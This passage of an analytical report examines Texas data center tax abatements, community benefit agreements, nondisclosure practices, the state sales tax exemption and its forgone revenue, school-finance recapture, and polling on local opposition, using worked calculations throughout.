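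The contract also includes a Community Engagement Agreement as Exhibit I. A promise in an exhibit can be as strong as any other term if it names an amount and a date, and if breaking it counts as a default under the main contract. Without those terms, a company can satisfy it with a few meetings and the kind of grants it was already making. Rowan's $300,000 for Lytle's firefighters, for instance, is less than 2 percent of the estimated tax break.

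An abatement signed in Haskell County on April 27, 2026, is more specific. As summarized in Civic IQ's *Haskell County Approves Tax Abatement Deal for $1B Data Center Project* (2026), it requires Ascendant Site Solutions LLC to make four payments:

- a payment in lieu of taxes, every year, of $425,000 or 25 percent of the county tax, whichever is greater
- $200,000 a year per phase for community investment
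- $400,000 a year per phase for public services
- $1.5 million for emergency support, once, within six months

On $1 billion of property at $0.45 per $100, the full tax would be $4.5 million, and the yearly payments would be:

$1,125,000 + $200,000 + $400,000 = $1,725,000

That is 38 percent of the full tax, compared with the 20 percent that Medina keeps. The community payments also don't shrink as the equipment loses value. The one-time $1.5 million arrives when a small county is most likely to need it, as construction workers and heavy trucks come in. But residents who hear only that Ascendant will pay $600,000 a year toward community needs won't know that the county is giving up several times as much in tax revenue.

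Other local governments can add their own abatements. Riecher reports in *Lytle council approves Project Cinco 80% tax incentive* that Lytle's city council also unanimously approved an 80 percent tax abatement for Rowan's campus. The site was outside the city limits at the time, so the city can abate taxes only if it annexes the land, which Rowan has said it wants.

### CloudBurst and the two $500 million figures

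Guadalupe County's agreement with CloudBurst Data Centers met more opposition. The commissioners rejected a first version in February 2026, then approved an abatement and a separate development agreement on April 21 by three votes to two. CloudBurst plans 10 to 12 buildings on a 706-acre site near the Hays County line, with its own gas-fired power.

The San Marcos Daily Record's *Guadalupe Co. passes Cloudburst Data Center development, tax agreements* (2026) reports that each phase of the data center gets a ten-year tax abatement from the date it is finished, starting at 90 percent and declining over time. CloudBurst must meet targets for investment, jobs and operation or risk repaying the tax. The development agreement lets CloudBurst build under the county's current rules even if those rules change. It also requires a 100-foot setback and becomes void if anyone uses the land for housing.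 County Judge Kyle Kutscher said he preferred a data center to 20,000 or more houses, which would cover more ground and use more resources.

The protection from new rules could be worth as much to CloudBurst as the abatement. If the legislature gives counties the powers Haden wants, Guadalupe County may have already agreed not to use some of them on this site, though a state law could override the contract.

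The Real Deal's *Cloudburst Data Centers secures incentives for $14B project* reports that the abatement is worth an estimated $500 million, and Community Impact's *$500M tax break approved for CloudBurst data center near New Braunfels* (2026) uses the same figure. The Daily Record gives $500 million as the project's minimum value. Both descriptions can be true, but one may have been mistaken for the other. At $0.45 per $100, the county would collect only $22.5 million over ten years on $500 million of property, so abating that tax could not cost it $500 million. To lose that much, it would have to excuse all the tax on about $11 billion of property for a decade. That is conceivable for a campus with a planned cost of $14.5 billion, but the estimate looks high because the percentage abated falls each year and equipment loses value.

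CloudBurst's own figures raise a similar problem. Its co-founder, Cynthia Thompson, told the commissioners that over ten years of abatement the company would still pay $488 million in taxes to the county, as well as $4.5 million a year for roads and $394,000 a year for the York Creek water district, according to Seguin Today's *CloudBurst officials unveil facts, more info on new data center*. Community Impact's 15-year revenue projection has $165.7 million for the county, $68.08 million for lateral roads and $5.89 million for the water district. Dividing the last two by 15 gives:

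$68,080,000 ÷ 15 ≈ $4.54 million a year

$5,890,000 ÷ 15 ≈ $393,000 a year

These match Thompson's figures almost exactly. The money for roads and the creek therefore appears to be ordinary tax, which any owner of the property would owe, and shouldn't count as community spending. The $488 million doesn't match anything in the projection and is almost three times what it shows the county receiving over a longer period.

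Commissioner Jacqueline Ott, who voted no, argued that the abatement probably wasn't needed. Other Texas counties had not given data centers abatements, and the companies were in a hurry to build. Brazoria's experience supports her argument. If Ott is right, the county gave up tax revenue for a project it would have had anyway and got only the conditions in return.

Bobby Levinski, a lawyer for owners of neighboring land, doubts that the conditions will hold. He worked in Austin when the city was signing many such deals, and told Van Leeuwen (2026) that companies eventually broke their agreements because they risked nothing worse than an ordinary tax bill. The county addresses this risk by requiring CloudBurst to keep operating for ten years after the abatement ends; otherwise, the county can recover all the tax it excused. The amount owed would therefore grow over time, from one year's abated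 tax if a company broke the agreement in its first year to as much as ten years' worth, due at once, if it left in year 12. Levinski is still right that repayment without interest or an added penalty only puts the company where it would have been with no abatement, and it would have had the use of the money in the meantime.

On July 20, 2026, the Data Center Action Coalition and local residents sued to stop both CloudBurst and Palomino Alpha. Community Impact's *Guadalupe County sued over data center development agreements* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the commissioners of inadequate notice, private negotiations and unlawful conflicts of interest. If a court voided the agreements, CloudBurst's abatement and the county's conditions would both end, but CloudBurst would still own or control the land.

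### What ten agreements contain

Local governments rarely publish community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises specified payments or conduct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten agreements for data centers in eight states, obtained mainly through public records requests. El Paso's is the only one from Texas. Only the agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is called a community benefits agreement, while the others have names like "development agreement".

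The federation, a nonprofit that studies science policy, looked for good practice rather than a representative sample, so the ten agreements can't show what is typical. Some may not be final, either. The federation calls them executed but says some of St. Louis's terms may still be under negotiation, and its source for Warrenton, Missouri, is a cost-benefit analysis.

Nine of the ten agreements deal with taxes, and eight include financial contributions. Six deal with water, five with noise and three with lighting, which is consistent with Public Citizen's finding in Texas. The table gives the amounts for the seven agreements that are most useful to compare.

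| Place | Community payments by the company | What the company gets in tax or other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million | No tax terms in the agreement |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | No abatement |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | Zoning rules frozen during construction |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | Rebate of about $529 million over 20 years |
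| Festus, Missouri | $45 million, including a fire station | No tax on equipment for five years, then partial payments |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | Pays 25 percent of most equipment taxes for 15 years |
| El Paso, Texas | None listed, apart from part of a road's cost | Up to $110 million for the first phase, $550 million for all |

A simple way to judge such a deal, which the federation suggests, is to add up the tax that the local government gives up and see whether the payments cover it. An abatement that saves a developer $90 a year for ten years should bring in at least $900. Cedar Rapids falls far short:

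$18 million ÷ $529 million = 3.4 percent

This test is too strict if the company would have gone elsewhere without the rebate, because the city would have received neither the payments nor the tax left after the rebate. Cedar Rapids expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property tax, so it would keep a large sum even after the rebate. The test is about right if the company would have built there anyway, but nobody outside the company can be sure which case applies. Lancaster, St. Louis and Frederick County show that a developer will sometimes agree to pay tens of millions of dollars without a local tax break. Those local governments have land use powers to bargain with, which Texas counties mostly lack.

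Many of the commitments are vague or optional. In Pima County, Arizona, the contributions are projections, and the developer has sole discretion over paying them. Marysville, Ohio, gets only "commercially reasonable" cooperation on roads. Lancaster's agreement has a detailed section on noise but no decibel limit, and the city can complain only once every two years. Frederick County's agreement does set a limit of 55 decibels at the property line, which anyone with a meter can check.

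The federation's own descriptions contradict its conclusion that none of the ten agreements has binding requirements on employment. El Paso reduces its payments to the developer if there are fewer than 50 jobs, and Warrenton charges the company more if it doesn't create 70 jobs paying an average of at least $100,000. Those terms are stricter than Medina County's.

It mainly advises governments not to lock in tax breaks for more than five years without a chance to renegotiate, because nobody yet knows how the value of these properties will change. Chapter 312 allows abatements of up to ten years, so a Texas county could offer five, or ten with a review halfway through.

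### A contract beside a gift

A letter of credit secures Lancaster's payments, so a bank has to pay if the developer doesn't. An ordinary abatement contract is less secure, but it still gives a county more recourse than a pledge in a news release.

| | Gift | Abatement contract |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceability | Money already paid is safe; a pledge may be hard to enforce | The county can end the abatement and recover tax, if the contract covers the failure |
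| Duration | Usually one payment | Up to ten years per phase, sometimes with later conditions |
| New owner | A paid gift is unaffected; an unpaid pledge may lapse | Depends on the transfer clause |
| Public disclosure | A vote if a government accepts it; often none for a charity | Notice and a vote; the state receives a copy |

Neighbors usually can't enforce the agreement themselves and have to rely on the county. If a data center's fans are too loud, a resident has to persuade the commissioners to act against a company that may by then be the county's largest taxpayer. Ending the abatement is also too severe a penalty for a small violation. A fixed fine for each night over the noise limit would be easier to impose, and the company would be more likely to believe the county would impose it.

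Data center campuses change hands, and developers often put each one in a separate company. Davis Polk's *Rowan $551 million project financing of Medina County, Texas, data center* names the borrower for Project Cinco as Rowan Cinco LLC, a company set up for the project, but the county signed with Rowan Land Resources. This is normal because lenders want a project's assets kept apart from its owner's other debts. But a county needs to know which company owes it money if something goes wrong, and whether that company owns anything.

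The ten agreements have very different rules for transfers. Frederick County must approve a new owner, and the obligations stay with the land. Marysville's developer can transfer the contract to a buyer without the city's consent and is released from liability once it gives notice. In El Paso, a lender that takes over the property has no obligations under the economic development agreement. A gift avoids these problems once the town has received the money, which is an advantage for a town with an immediate need, such as a fire engine.

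Disclosure rules mainly cover the agreement itself. Under Chapter 312, the appraisal district must send the Comptroller a copy of every agreement by July 1 of the following year, and a county with a website must link to the state's information about the agreement. The state also receives the property's appraised value for three years after an abatement ends, so residents can eventually find out whether the tax base grew as promised.

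### What nondisclosure agreements hide

Most of this disclosure comes after the vote. During negotiations, a nondisclosure agreement can prevent local officials from naming the company or describing its plans. In 2025, Hood County's commissioners approved a letter supporting a property tax waiver for a company that had not been publicly identified. An economic development official from the city of Granbury told the commissioners that she couldn't answer their questions because she had signed a nondisclosure agreement (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026, *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy*). The commissioners unanimously withdrew the letter in January 2026, after residents objected.

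Fort Worth approved incentives for a Meta data center before the public knew that Meta was behind it. Meta negotiated through shell companies registered in Delaware, using Winner, LLC in Fort Worth and Wurldwide, LLC in El Paso. Delaware doesn't require companies to disclose their owners.

Nondisclosure agreements can also cover water. In February 2026, the Red River Authority, a water agency, signed one with a developer interested in Crowell, a North Texas town of about 600 people where residents were under orders to cut their water use by 40 percent. The authority's general manager, Fabian Heaney, said the company's proposal contained proprietary technical information. The authority turned the developer down in May because it didn't have enough water, and said its board would have considered any deal in public.

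Companies defend nondisclosure agreements mainly as a way to protect information from competitors. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said that a company's methods of cooling and saving electricity give it an edge over rivals, and that early in its search for a site it may not know whether it will build at all. He also said local officials see more information under a nondisclosure agreement than they would without one. Brandon Shelby, a lawyer who advises cities, said private negotiation gets taxpayers a better deal and that every economic development project in Texas involves some confidentiality. Tracy Hester, an environmental law professor at the University of Houston, didn't think data centers were more secretive than other large industries, but said more people notice because data centers are arriving faster.

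These are fair reasons to protect a cooling design, but weaker reasons to hide the company's name, or the fact that the project is a data center, from people who will live next to it. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen argues that companies now have an incentive to conceal a project as long as they can, because opposition starts when residents find out. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene campus, told state grid officials that local outreach typically begins after it has secured the land and begun choosing contractors and arranging finance. By then, residents have little chance of changing the plan. In spring 2026, Microsoft said it would stop using nondisclosure agreements, which suggests a large company can do without them.

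Tanner Crutcher, the county judge of Delta County, objects to using abatements to get information. The county's commissioners passed a resolution against abatements for data centers in March 2026, and he wants the legislature to require disclosure without a financial incentive. Chapter 312 currently keeps a company's descriptions of its equipment and activities confidential until the abatement agreement is signed, and these include some of what residents most want to know. A county that wanted residents to see the cooling plans during the 30-day notice period would have to ask the company to release them, and could refuse to vote until the company did.

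## The state sales tax exemption and the gain in local tax revenue

A Texas county has to vote in public before it gives up property tax on a data center. The state does not vote on each sales tax exemption, because a 2013 law entitles any data center that meets certain terms to claim one. The Texas Comptroller certifies the data center based on the company's promises and later checks whether the company kept them.

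### Who qualifies, and for what

Harvey Hilderbran, then a state representative from Kerrville, wrote House Bill 1223, which created the exemption. Supporters argued that Texas was losing projects to states with similar tax breaks. The bill passed the Senate 23 to 8 and the House 143 to 1, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks*. In 2015, lawmakers added a longer exemption for larger data centers.

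| | Qualifying data center | Large data center |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100,000 square feet | 250,000 square feet |
| Investment within five years | $200 million | $500 million |
| New jobs | 20 | 40 |
| Reserved transmission capacity | None | 20 megawatts |
| Length of exemption | 10 or 15 years, depending on investment | Up to 20 years |

The jobs must pay at least 120 percent of the county's average weekly wage. The law also requires a single company to occupy the space. *S.B. No. 2888*, state senator Cook's 2025 bill to amend the exemption, reproduces the rule that the company must either lease the space from a qualifying owner or operator or occupy space that was not a data center before.

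A certified data center doesn't pay the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, software, cooling systems, emergency generators, plumbing or office equipment. It also doesn't pay the tax on electricity, which most states with such exemptions still tax. The exemption doesn't cover the local sales taxes that cities and some counties charge.

The saving is large beside the gifts described earlier. To save as much as QTS is spending on Turkey's water tower, a data center would need to buy only $48 million of equipment:

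$3,000,000 ÷ 6.25% = $48,000,000

The planned investment at the campus outside Turkey is more than 200 times that amount. The tenant often buys the servers, so the company that saves the tax may not be the one that pays for the tower. The Comptroller refused a records request for the amount each data center saves, citing a state law that protects business information, so residents can't compare a company's gifts with its tax break.

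Companies have five years to meet the investment and job requirements but can stop paying the tax immediately. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported from a Senate Finance Committee hearing that the Comptroller had certified 138 data centers and audited 20 by July 2026. Six of the 20 had broken the terms, at least four by creating too few jobs, and must repay the tax. The 20 were not a random sample, so the failure rate among the others could be quite different.

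The law sets no limit on the exemption's total cost. Nine early projects had to invest a combined $2.7 billion but invested more than $9.1 billion, according to *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* (Gainey, 2026). Their tax savings grew with that spending, while the number of jobs they had to create stayed the same.

### What the state gives up

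Forgone revenue is the tax a government would have collected without an exemption, other things equal. Before the exemption took effect, the state estimated that it would forgo about $14.6 million over the exemption's first two budget years. The actual loss was lower for a while, then rose quickly once companies began to build data centers for AI.

| Fiscal year | Forgone state sales tax |
|---|---|
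| 2015 | $5.4 million |
| 2023 | More than $150 million |
| 2025 | A little over $1 billion |
| 2026 | At least $1.3 billion |
| 2028 and 2029 together | $3.2 billion to $3.3 billion |
| 2030 | Nearly $1.8 billion |

Sources disagree about which two years the $3.2 billion covers. The Texas Tribune (2026) said in April that it covered "the next two years", and Shelley dates it to 2026 and 2027. Gainey and Texas Policy Research put a nearly identical $3.3 billion in fiscal 2028 and 2029, the state's next two-year budget. The later dates fit better. If the cost rises evenly from $1.3 billion in 2026 to $1.8 billion in 2030, the total is about $2.7 billion for 2026 and 2027 and $3.2 billion for 2028 and 2029.

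All the forecasts are probably too low. The Texas Comptroller's 2025 *Tax Exemptions & Tax Incidence Report* used revenue projections from October 2023. Only ten data centers had qualified by the end of fiscal 2020, but the Comptroller approved 59 in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026 and expected about ten more a month. Brad Reynolds, the office's chief revenue estimator, told senators that "the next estimate will be significantly higher".

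### The $343 million beside the exemption

The Tribune's article on community spending, as republished by San Angelo LIVE!, compares the $343 million with at least $3 billion in forgone sales tax over two years. The $343 million covers only about one year, so the comparison makes the companies' spending look smaller relative to the forgone tax than it is. Fiscal 2026 covers almost the same 12 months as the Tribune's count, because Texas's fiscal year runs from September through August.

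| Community spending | Forgone sales tax | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One year, $343 million | One year (fiscal 2026), $1.3 billion | 26 percent |
| One year, $343 million | Two years (fiscal 2028–29), $3.2 billion | 11 percent |
| Two years at the same pace, $686 million | Two years (fiscal 2028–29), $3.2 billion | 21 percent |

The first row is the fairest comparison. For every dollar that companies gave or invested in community needs, the state gave up about $3.80 in sales tax. Companies have promised to pay some of the $343 million over several years, while the $1.3 billion in forgone tax is for a single year, so the true ratio is probably less favorable to the companies. The $41.4 million that can be traced to particular payments equals 3 percent of that year's forgone tax.

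Local governments also give up money. In *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, Cobler and Keemahill (2026) found 53 local tax agreements covering 34 data centers. The agreements guarantee a total of 465 jobs, about 14 per data center, and roughly half of the agreements require none. Abatements can last ten years, so the $1 billion total can't be added to one year of sales tax. The total may also be too low, because the published estimate for CloudBurst and the maximum for El Paso's agreement add up to $1.05 billion by themselves, although both may be too high.

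The state loses sales tax revenue that would help pay for schools, health care and highways throughout Texas, while the gifts go to a few places near data centers. Turkey can gain much more than it loses, because its share of $1.3 billion in state spending would never have paid for a water tower. A town with no data center nearby bears part of the cost and receives none of the gifts.

### Would the data centers have come anyway?

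Texas loses sales tax revenue only on data centers that it would have attracted without the exemption. If a company would otherwise have built in Virginia, Texas could not have taxed its servers.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition argues that the exemption keeps companies investing in Texas because it makes replacing their equipment every few years cheaper. He told the Tribune that repeal would send a "hostile message". Texas is one of 37 states with a tax exemption for data centers, so companies have many alternatives. A study the coalition commissioned from the accounting firm PwC found that data centers directly supported more than 103,000 jobs in Texas in 2024 and added $65.8 billion to the state's economy.

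Critics think land and electricity matter more than the exemption. Dick Lavine, a former analyst at the left-leaning group Every Texan, said that companies will readily take money a state offers but don't choose sites on that basis. His former colleague Halbrook (2026), in *Testimony to Senate Finance Committee on Fiscal Effects of Data Centers*, cites a 2025 study in Georgia that found 70 percent of data center projects there had not needed subsidies. The timing of the Texas boom also suggests that the exemption was not its main cause. Under the same tax break, ten data centers qualified in the first seven years and 59 in less than one year after demand for AI took off. The exemption could still have influenced which state got them.

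At the July hearing, Comptroller officials said data centers with several tenants would probably keep coming without the exemption. This is limited evidence about data centers as a whole, because the law favors buildings with a single occupant. The largest AI campuses usually have just one tenant, which stands to save much more tax.

A simple calculation shows how many data centers the exemption would have to attract. Without it, governments would collect both sales tax and all other taxes from the data centers that came anyway, and nothing from the rest. The exemption therefore pays for itself if the share that would have come anyway is below:

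other taxes ÷ (other taxes + forgone sales tax)

In April, Diorio cited $3.2 billion in other state and local taxes from data centers in 2024. With forgone sales tax of $1.1 billion, Shelley's figure for 2025, the break-even share is:

$3.2 billion ÷ ($3.2 billion + $1.1 billion) = 74 percent

On the industry's figures, and with Georgia's 70 percent, the exemption comes out slightly ahead. But the $3.2 billion includes sales tax from data centers that don't qualify for the exemption, and so weren't attracted by it. Removing $700 million for them would lower the break-even share to 69 percent, enough to reverse the result. On the other hand, Diorio gave a higher total of $4.5 billion at the time of the July hearing, which would raise the share to 80 percent. The Texas Association of Business' *TAB Provides Testimony to Texas House State Affairs Interim Committee* treats all of the industry's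 taxes, more than $3 billion a year, as a return on the incentives. That would be right only if no data center would have come without them.

Nathan Jensen, who studies economic development at the University of Texas at Austin, argued that Texas could lose half the investment and still be better off by taxing the other half in full. This is true of the sales tax, since the state now collects none of it from these projects. But total tax revenue would fall from the industry's $3.2 billion to about $2.15 billion if Texas lost half the data centers.

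Georgia's figure may not apply to Texas, where cheap land and fast connections to the grid could make the exemption less important. How much it matters also varies by project. A company that needs to be close to customers in Dallas has fewer alternatives than one that only needs a gigawatt of power and could find it in several states.

### What a data center adds to the tax rolls

Property tax is usually the largest public benefit the industry can offer a rural county. A county taxes the land and buildings, as it would for a warehouse, but it also taxes the equipment inside. In a data center full of AI servers, the equipment can be worth more than the building.

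Texans for Economic Liberty, a pro-industry advocacy group, commissioned the consulting firm TXP to forecast this revenue. TXP expects existing data centers to generate $2.3 billion in local property tax in 2027, according to Trapnell, in *How Data Centers Could Deliver $5 Billion Windfall for Texans by 2028*. About three-quarters of that would go to schools. Projects under construction would bring the total to $5.1 billion in 2028. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*, reports that economists think the money could pay for more services or reduce property tax bills.

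The $5.1 billion would equal nearly 6 percent of the property tax Texas local governments levied in 2025, and about 15 times the Tribune's count of community spending. The estimate assumes that everything now under construction opens on time. PwC's study also attributed $2.3 billion in local taxes of all kinds to data centers in 2024, three years earlier, so the two studies must be measuring different things.

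Servers lose value much faster than buildings because newer chips can make them uneconomic within a few years. Tax revenue is therefore highest right after a data center opens and falls until the owner replaces the servers.

### Why schools may keep little of the gain

A school district with a new data center collects much more tax but may have hardly any more to spend. Texas calculates how much operating money each district should have, based mainly on the number and needs of its students. The district raises part of this amount from property tax, and the state provides the rest:

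state aid = amount the district should have − local share

State aid falls as the local share rises. If the local share exceeds what the district is entitled to, the state takes the excess through recapture, which Texans often call "Robin Hood".

Suppose a small school district is entitled to $4 million a year and raises $1.5 million of it locally. The state pays the other $2.5 million. A data center then adds $1 billion of taxable property, which yields $6 million at a tax rate of $0.60 per $100. The district now raises $7.5 million, so state aid drops to zero, the state recaptures $3.5 million, and the district has the same $4 million as before.

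School districts keep some of the gain. Recapture doesn't apply to the separate tax that repays school bonds, so a data center's taxes can cover much of what homeowners would otherwise pay for a new school. A district can also keep the revenue from up to eight cents of extra operating tax per $100 of property value. When property values grow quickly, the state lowers a district's main operating tax rate, which helps taxpayers rather than the school.

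Most of the gain in operating tax goes to the state budget, as lower aid and higher recapture. This helps the industry's case, and neither side makes much of it. If schools receive three-quarters of the $2.3 billion forecast for 2027, and three-quarters of that is operating tax, the state could save up to:

$2.3 billion × 75% × 75% ≈ $1.3 billion

That is close to the $1.4 billion in sales tax the state would forgo in fiscal 2027 if the cost rises evenly. But it would save the same amount on any data center that came without the exemption.

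Shelley identifies two gas power plants, in Brazoria and Reeves counties, that have school tax breaks under a newer state program, the Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation Act. Both plants probably serve data centers.

### One data center over ten years

The following example uses a hypothetical $1 billion data center outside any city's limits. It assumes that:

- The land and buildings are worth $300 million and keep that value.
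- The servers cost $700 million. The county taxes them at 80 percent of their cost in the first year, then 60, 40, 20 and 10 percent.
- The owner replaces all the servers at the start of year six, for the same price.
- The county's tax rate is $0.45 per $100. The school district charges $0.60 for operations and $0.20 for debt. All rates stay the same.
- State school-finance rules cancel out the whole gain in operating tax.
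- The state exempts the servers from its sales tax. The example leaves out the exemption for electricity and other equipment, and taxes for hospital and water districts.

In the first year, the taxable value is:

$300 million + ($700 million × 80%) = $860 million

By year five, it has fallen to $370 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
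| County tax, no abatement | 3.87 | 1.67 | 26.7 |
| County tax, with an 80 percent abatement | 0.77 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| School debt tax | 1.72 | 0.74 | 11.9 |
| School operating tax, which benefits the state | 5.16 | 2.22 | 35.6 |
| State sales tax forgone on servers | 43.75 | 0 | 87.5 |

After depreciation, the county would get $26.7 million over the decade. Multiplying the $1 billion price by the tax rate, without accounting for depreciation, would give an estimate of $45 million. If the owner never replaced the servers, and their value stayed at 10 percent of their cost after year five, the county would get $21.7 million.

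The result for the state depends on whether the data center would have come without the exemption. If it would have, the exemption costs the state $87.5 million, because the school savings would have arrived anyway. If not, the exemption costs nothing and the state gains $35.6 million. All the property taxes in the example total $74.3 million without an abatement, which gives a break-even share of 46 percent under the earlier formula. That is well below the 74 percent calculated from the industry's figures, which include taxes the example leaves out. At Georgia's 70 percent, the exemption would lose money in this example.

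The decline between replacements is a problem for a small county. Hall County's existing property, worth $288 million, would yield about $1.3 million a year at this rate. The data center would bring in three times as much in its first year, but the county's yearly revenue would fall by $2.2 million between years one and five, which is more than all the existing property yields. State law lets the commissioners make up for falling values by raising the rate, which would shift some of the cost to homeowners and farmers. A cautious county could spend the early revenue on roads and equipment instead of hiring deputies it might not be able to pay later.

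### The tax compared with a gift

Without an abatement, the county in the example would collect enough in the first year to buy Turkey's $3 million tower, and nearly nine times that price over ten years. With an 80 percent abatement, it would collect $5.3 million over the decade. Because later money is worth less, those payments are worth about $4.2 million at the outset at a 5 percent discount rate, only about $1.2 million more than the tower's price.

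If a data center would have come either way, a county that grants it an 80 percent abatement and receives a $3 million gift ends up with far less money than a county that does neither. It gives up $21.4 million, about seven times the value of the gift.

But a gift can help places that the tax doesn't. A city can't tax a campus outside its limits, so a town like Turkey may get no property tax from the data center next to it, even if it has to deal with the construction traffic. Without a gift, such a town or a volunteer fire department would realistically have to ask the county for a share of its new revenue. A gift also arrives at once and doesn't fall with the price of servers.

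Microsoft's decision in 2026 to pay its full share of local property tax can therefore be worth more to a county than a large gift. In the example, the owner would pay the county an extra $21.4 million over ten years without an 80 percent abatement. If the owner gave up the abatement after five years, as Microsoft did partway through its 2021 agreement with Medina County, the county would gain $10.7 million if the owner replaced the servers and $6.7 million if it didn't. The commissioners, rather than the company, would decide how to spend the money. Microsoft's pledge covers only local property tax, so the company could still claim the state's sales tax exemption.

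### Proposals to end the exemption

In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott asked lawmakers to use the session that opens in January 2027 to repeal the exemption and "other outdated or unnecessary incentives" for data centers. Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, called it a striking request from a Republican who had described Texas as the epicenter of AI development. Abbott also wanted data centers to pay for their own grid connections, use closed-loop cooling and report their electricity and water use each year. The Data Center Coalition welcomed the proposals as a whole and said the industry already followed many of them, but it continues to defend the exemption.

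Senator Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, voted for the sales tax exemption in 2013 and for its expansion in 2015, but she is now a leading opponent. *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation to repeal data center sales* (Marley, 2026) reports that she had filed a bill to repeal the exemption by November 9, 2026. She called the loss of revenue "unsustainable", according to KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026).

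Groups that rarely agree support repealing the exemption. The group Every Texan wants the money for schools and health care, while Texas Policy Research objects to the government favoring one industry. State leaders have also told agencies to plan for 3 percent cuts in 2028 and 2029, which adds to the pressure for repeal. Lawmakers could instead keep the exemption but shorten it, stop exempting electricity, or require more jobs. Witnesses at the July hearing also asked for better reporting on water and power use, according to Industry Insider.

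Other states' decisions affect how much Texas would risk. By late July, Halbrook had counted bills in 25 states to end or limit sales tax exemptions for data centers, six of which had passed. Maine had repealed all its tax breaks for the industry, and the governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio had suspended theirs. A company that leaves Texas over the sales tax has fewer places to go if other states tax servers too.

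The hardest question is whether to keep honoring the exemptions that data centers already have. Senators discussed this, according to *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (Warner and Thornton, 2026), a client alert from Holland & Knight, the law firm that set up a trade association for data center companies in Texas. Warner and Thornton argue that Texas has historically treated such incentives as commitments. The state did so when it ended Chapter 313, a program of school property tax breaks for manufacturers and other companies. It stopped processing applications after 2022 but kept the tax breaks it had already approved, and Shelley found that some of those don't begin until 2043.

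If lawmakers treat the sales tax exemption the same way, repeal would raise little money at first. A large data center certified in 2026 could keep buying servers without paying state sales tax until 2046, and developers would have good reason to get certified before the law changed. Ending existing exemptions would raise money much sooner, but companies that chose Texas partly because of a 20-year promise could fairly complain.

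## Whether the money changes opinion and decisions

State leaders turned against the industry's sales tax exemption within the same year that data center companies gave or invested $343 million in Texas communities. The money may still have had an effect, since opposition might have been stronger without it. A company building outside Turkey, Texas, also has more reason to care about opinion there than in Houston. A gift could change minds or fail to, whether the company gives to win support, as Lozano Carver infers, or to be a good neighbor, as the companies say.

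### How a gift could work

Money could affect a town in at least four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

| How the money might work | What one would expect to see | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| It compensates people for noise, traffic or pressure on water | Support rises most among people who bear the burden and receive the money, and rises with the amount | The company also changed the project to reduce the burden |
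| It makes the company familiar | Support grows over months of contact, even where gifts are small | Opponents give up once construction starts |
| It makes an institution dependent | Groups with grants criticize the company less than similar groups without them | The company chose groups that already liked it |
| It leaves officials feeling obliged | Gifts cluster before votes, and officials who accepted them become more favorable | Companies give where they build, which is also where officials vote on their projects |

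To rule out the explanations in the last column, a researcher would need a dated list of gifts, a record of votes, and a measure of local opinion from before the first gift.

### What Texans told pollsters

The Texas Politics Project (2026), a research group at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed 1,200 registered voters online from August 5 to 13. It asked whether they would "support or oppose the construction of a data center in your community". Fifty-seven percent opposed it, including 41 percent who strongly opposed it, and 30 percent supported it. The margin of error was 2.83 points, or 3.58 after accounting for weighting. The group's June poll, also of 1,200 voters, found 56 percent opposed and 29 percent in favor, so opinion barely changed over the summer.

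In August, opposition was equally common in suburbs and rural areas, at 60 percent in both. It was lower among city residents. *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reports that in June, 45 percent of them opposed a local data center and 36 percent supported one. Companies give mainly where they build, so most Texans who dislike data centers will never use a water tower or fire engine that the companies paid for.

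The August poll also asked voters what effect building more data centers would have in 13 areas. Voters were fairly optimistic about local employment, where 49 percent expected a positive effect and 24 percent a negative one, and about local government tax revenue (42 to 26). They were much more pessimistic about water supply (18 to 57), local energy bills (20 to 56) and the quality of life nearby (22 to 55).

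More people expected a gain in tax revenue than supported a data center in their own community. The difference gives a minimum for the share who expected the revenue and still didn't support one:

42% − 30% = 12%

Advertising the financial benefits to these voters would tell them something they already believe.

National polls also show that most people oppose data centers. In a Quinnipiac University poll released in March, 65 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community (Quorum Report, *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers*, 2026). Given three possible reasons, 72 percent of opponents chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise, none of which a gift to a museum addresses.

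Gallup found more opposition that same month when it asked about building a data center "in your area to support artificial intelligence" (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that opposition rose by 12 points in four months. The highest figure comes from a poll for the energy news company Heatmap (TechRadar, 2026).

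| Poll | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Opposed to a local data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, first survey | Ending in March | U.S. adults | 49 percent |
| Quinnipiac | March | Americans | 65 percent |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Americans | 71 percent |
| Texas Politics Project | June | 1,200 Texas registered voters | 56 percent |
| Annenberg, second survey | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 U.S. adult citizens | 61 percent |
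| Texas Politics Project | August 5–13 | 1,200 Texas registered voters | 57 percent |
| Heatmap | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | 75 percent |

The results from the two pollsters at the extremes in March differ by 22 points, far too much for chance alone. The mention of AI in Gallup's question seems to explain little of the gap. In April, the polling firm Change Research (2026) described data centers to some voters as powering technologies such as AI and to others as storing and processing data. Support for building them nationally was 35 percent with the mention of AI, only slightly lower than without it. Other differences, such as how a pollster recruits people or whether it offers a neutral answer, may matter more. Comparing one pollster's results over time is therefore safer than comparing Texas in August with the country in March.

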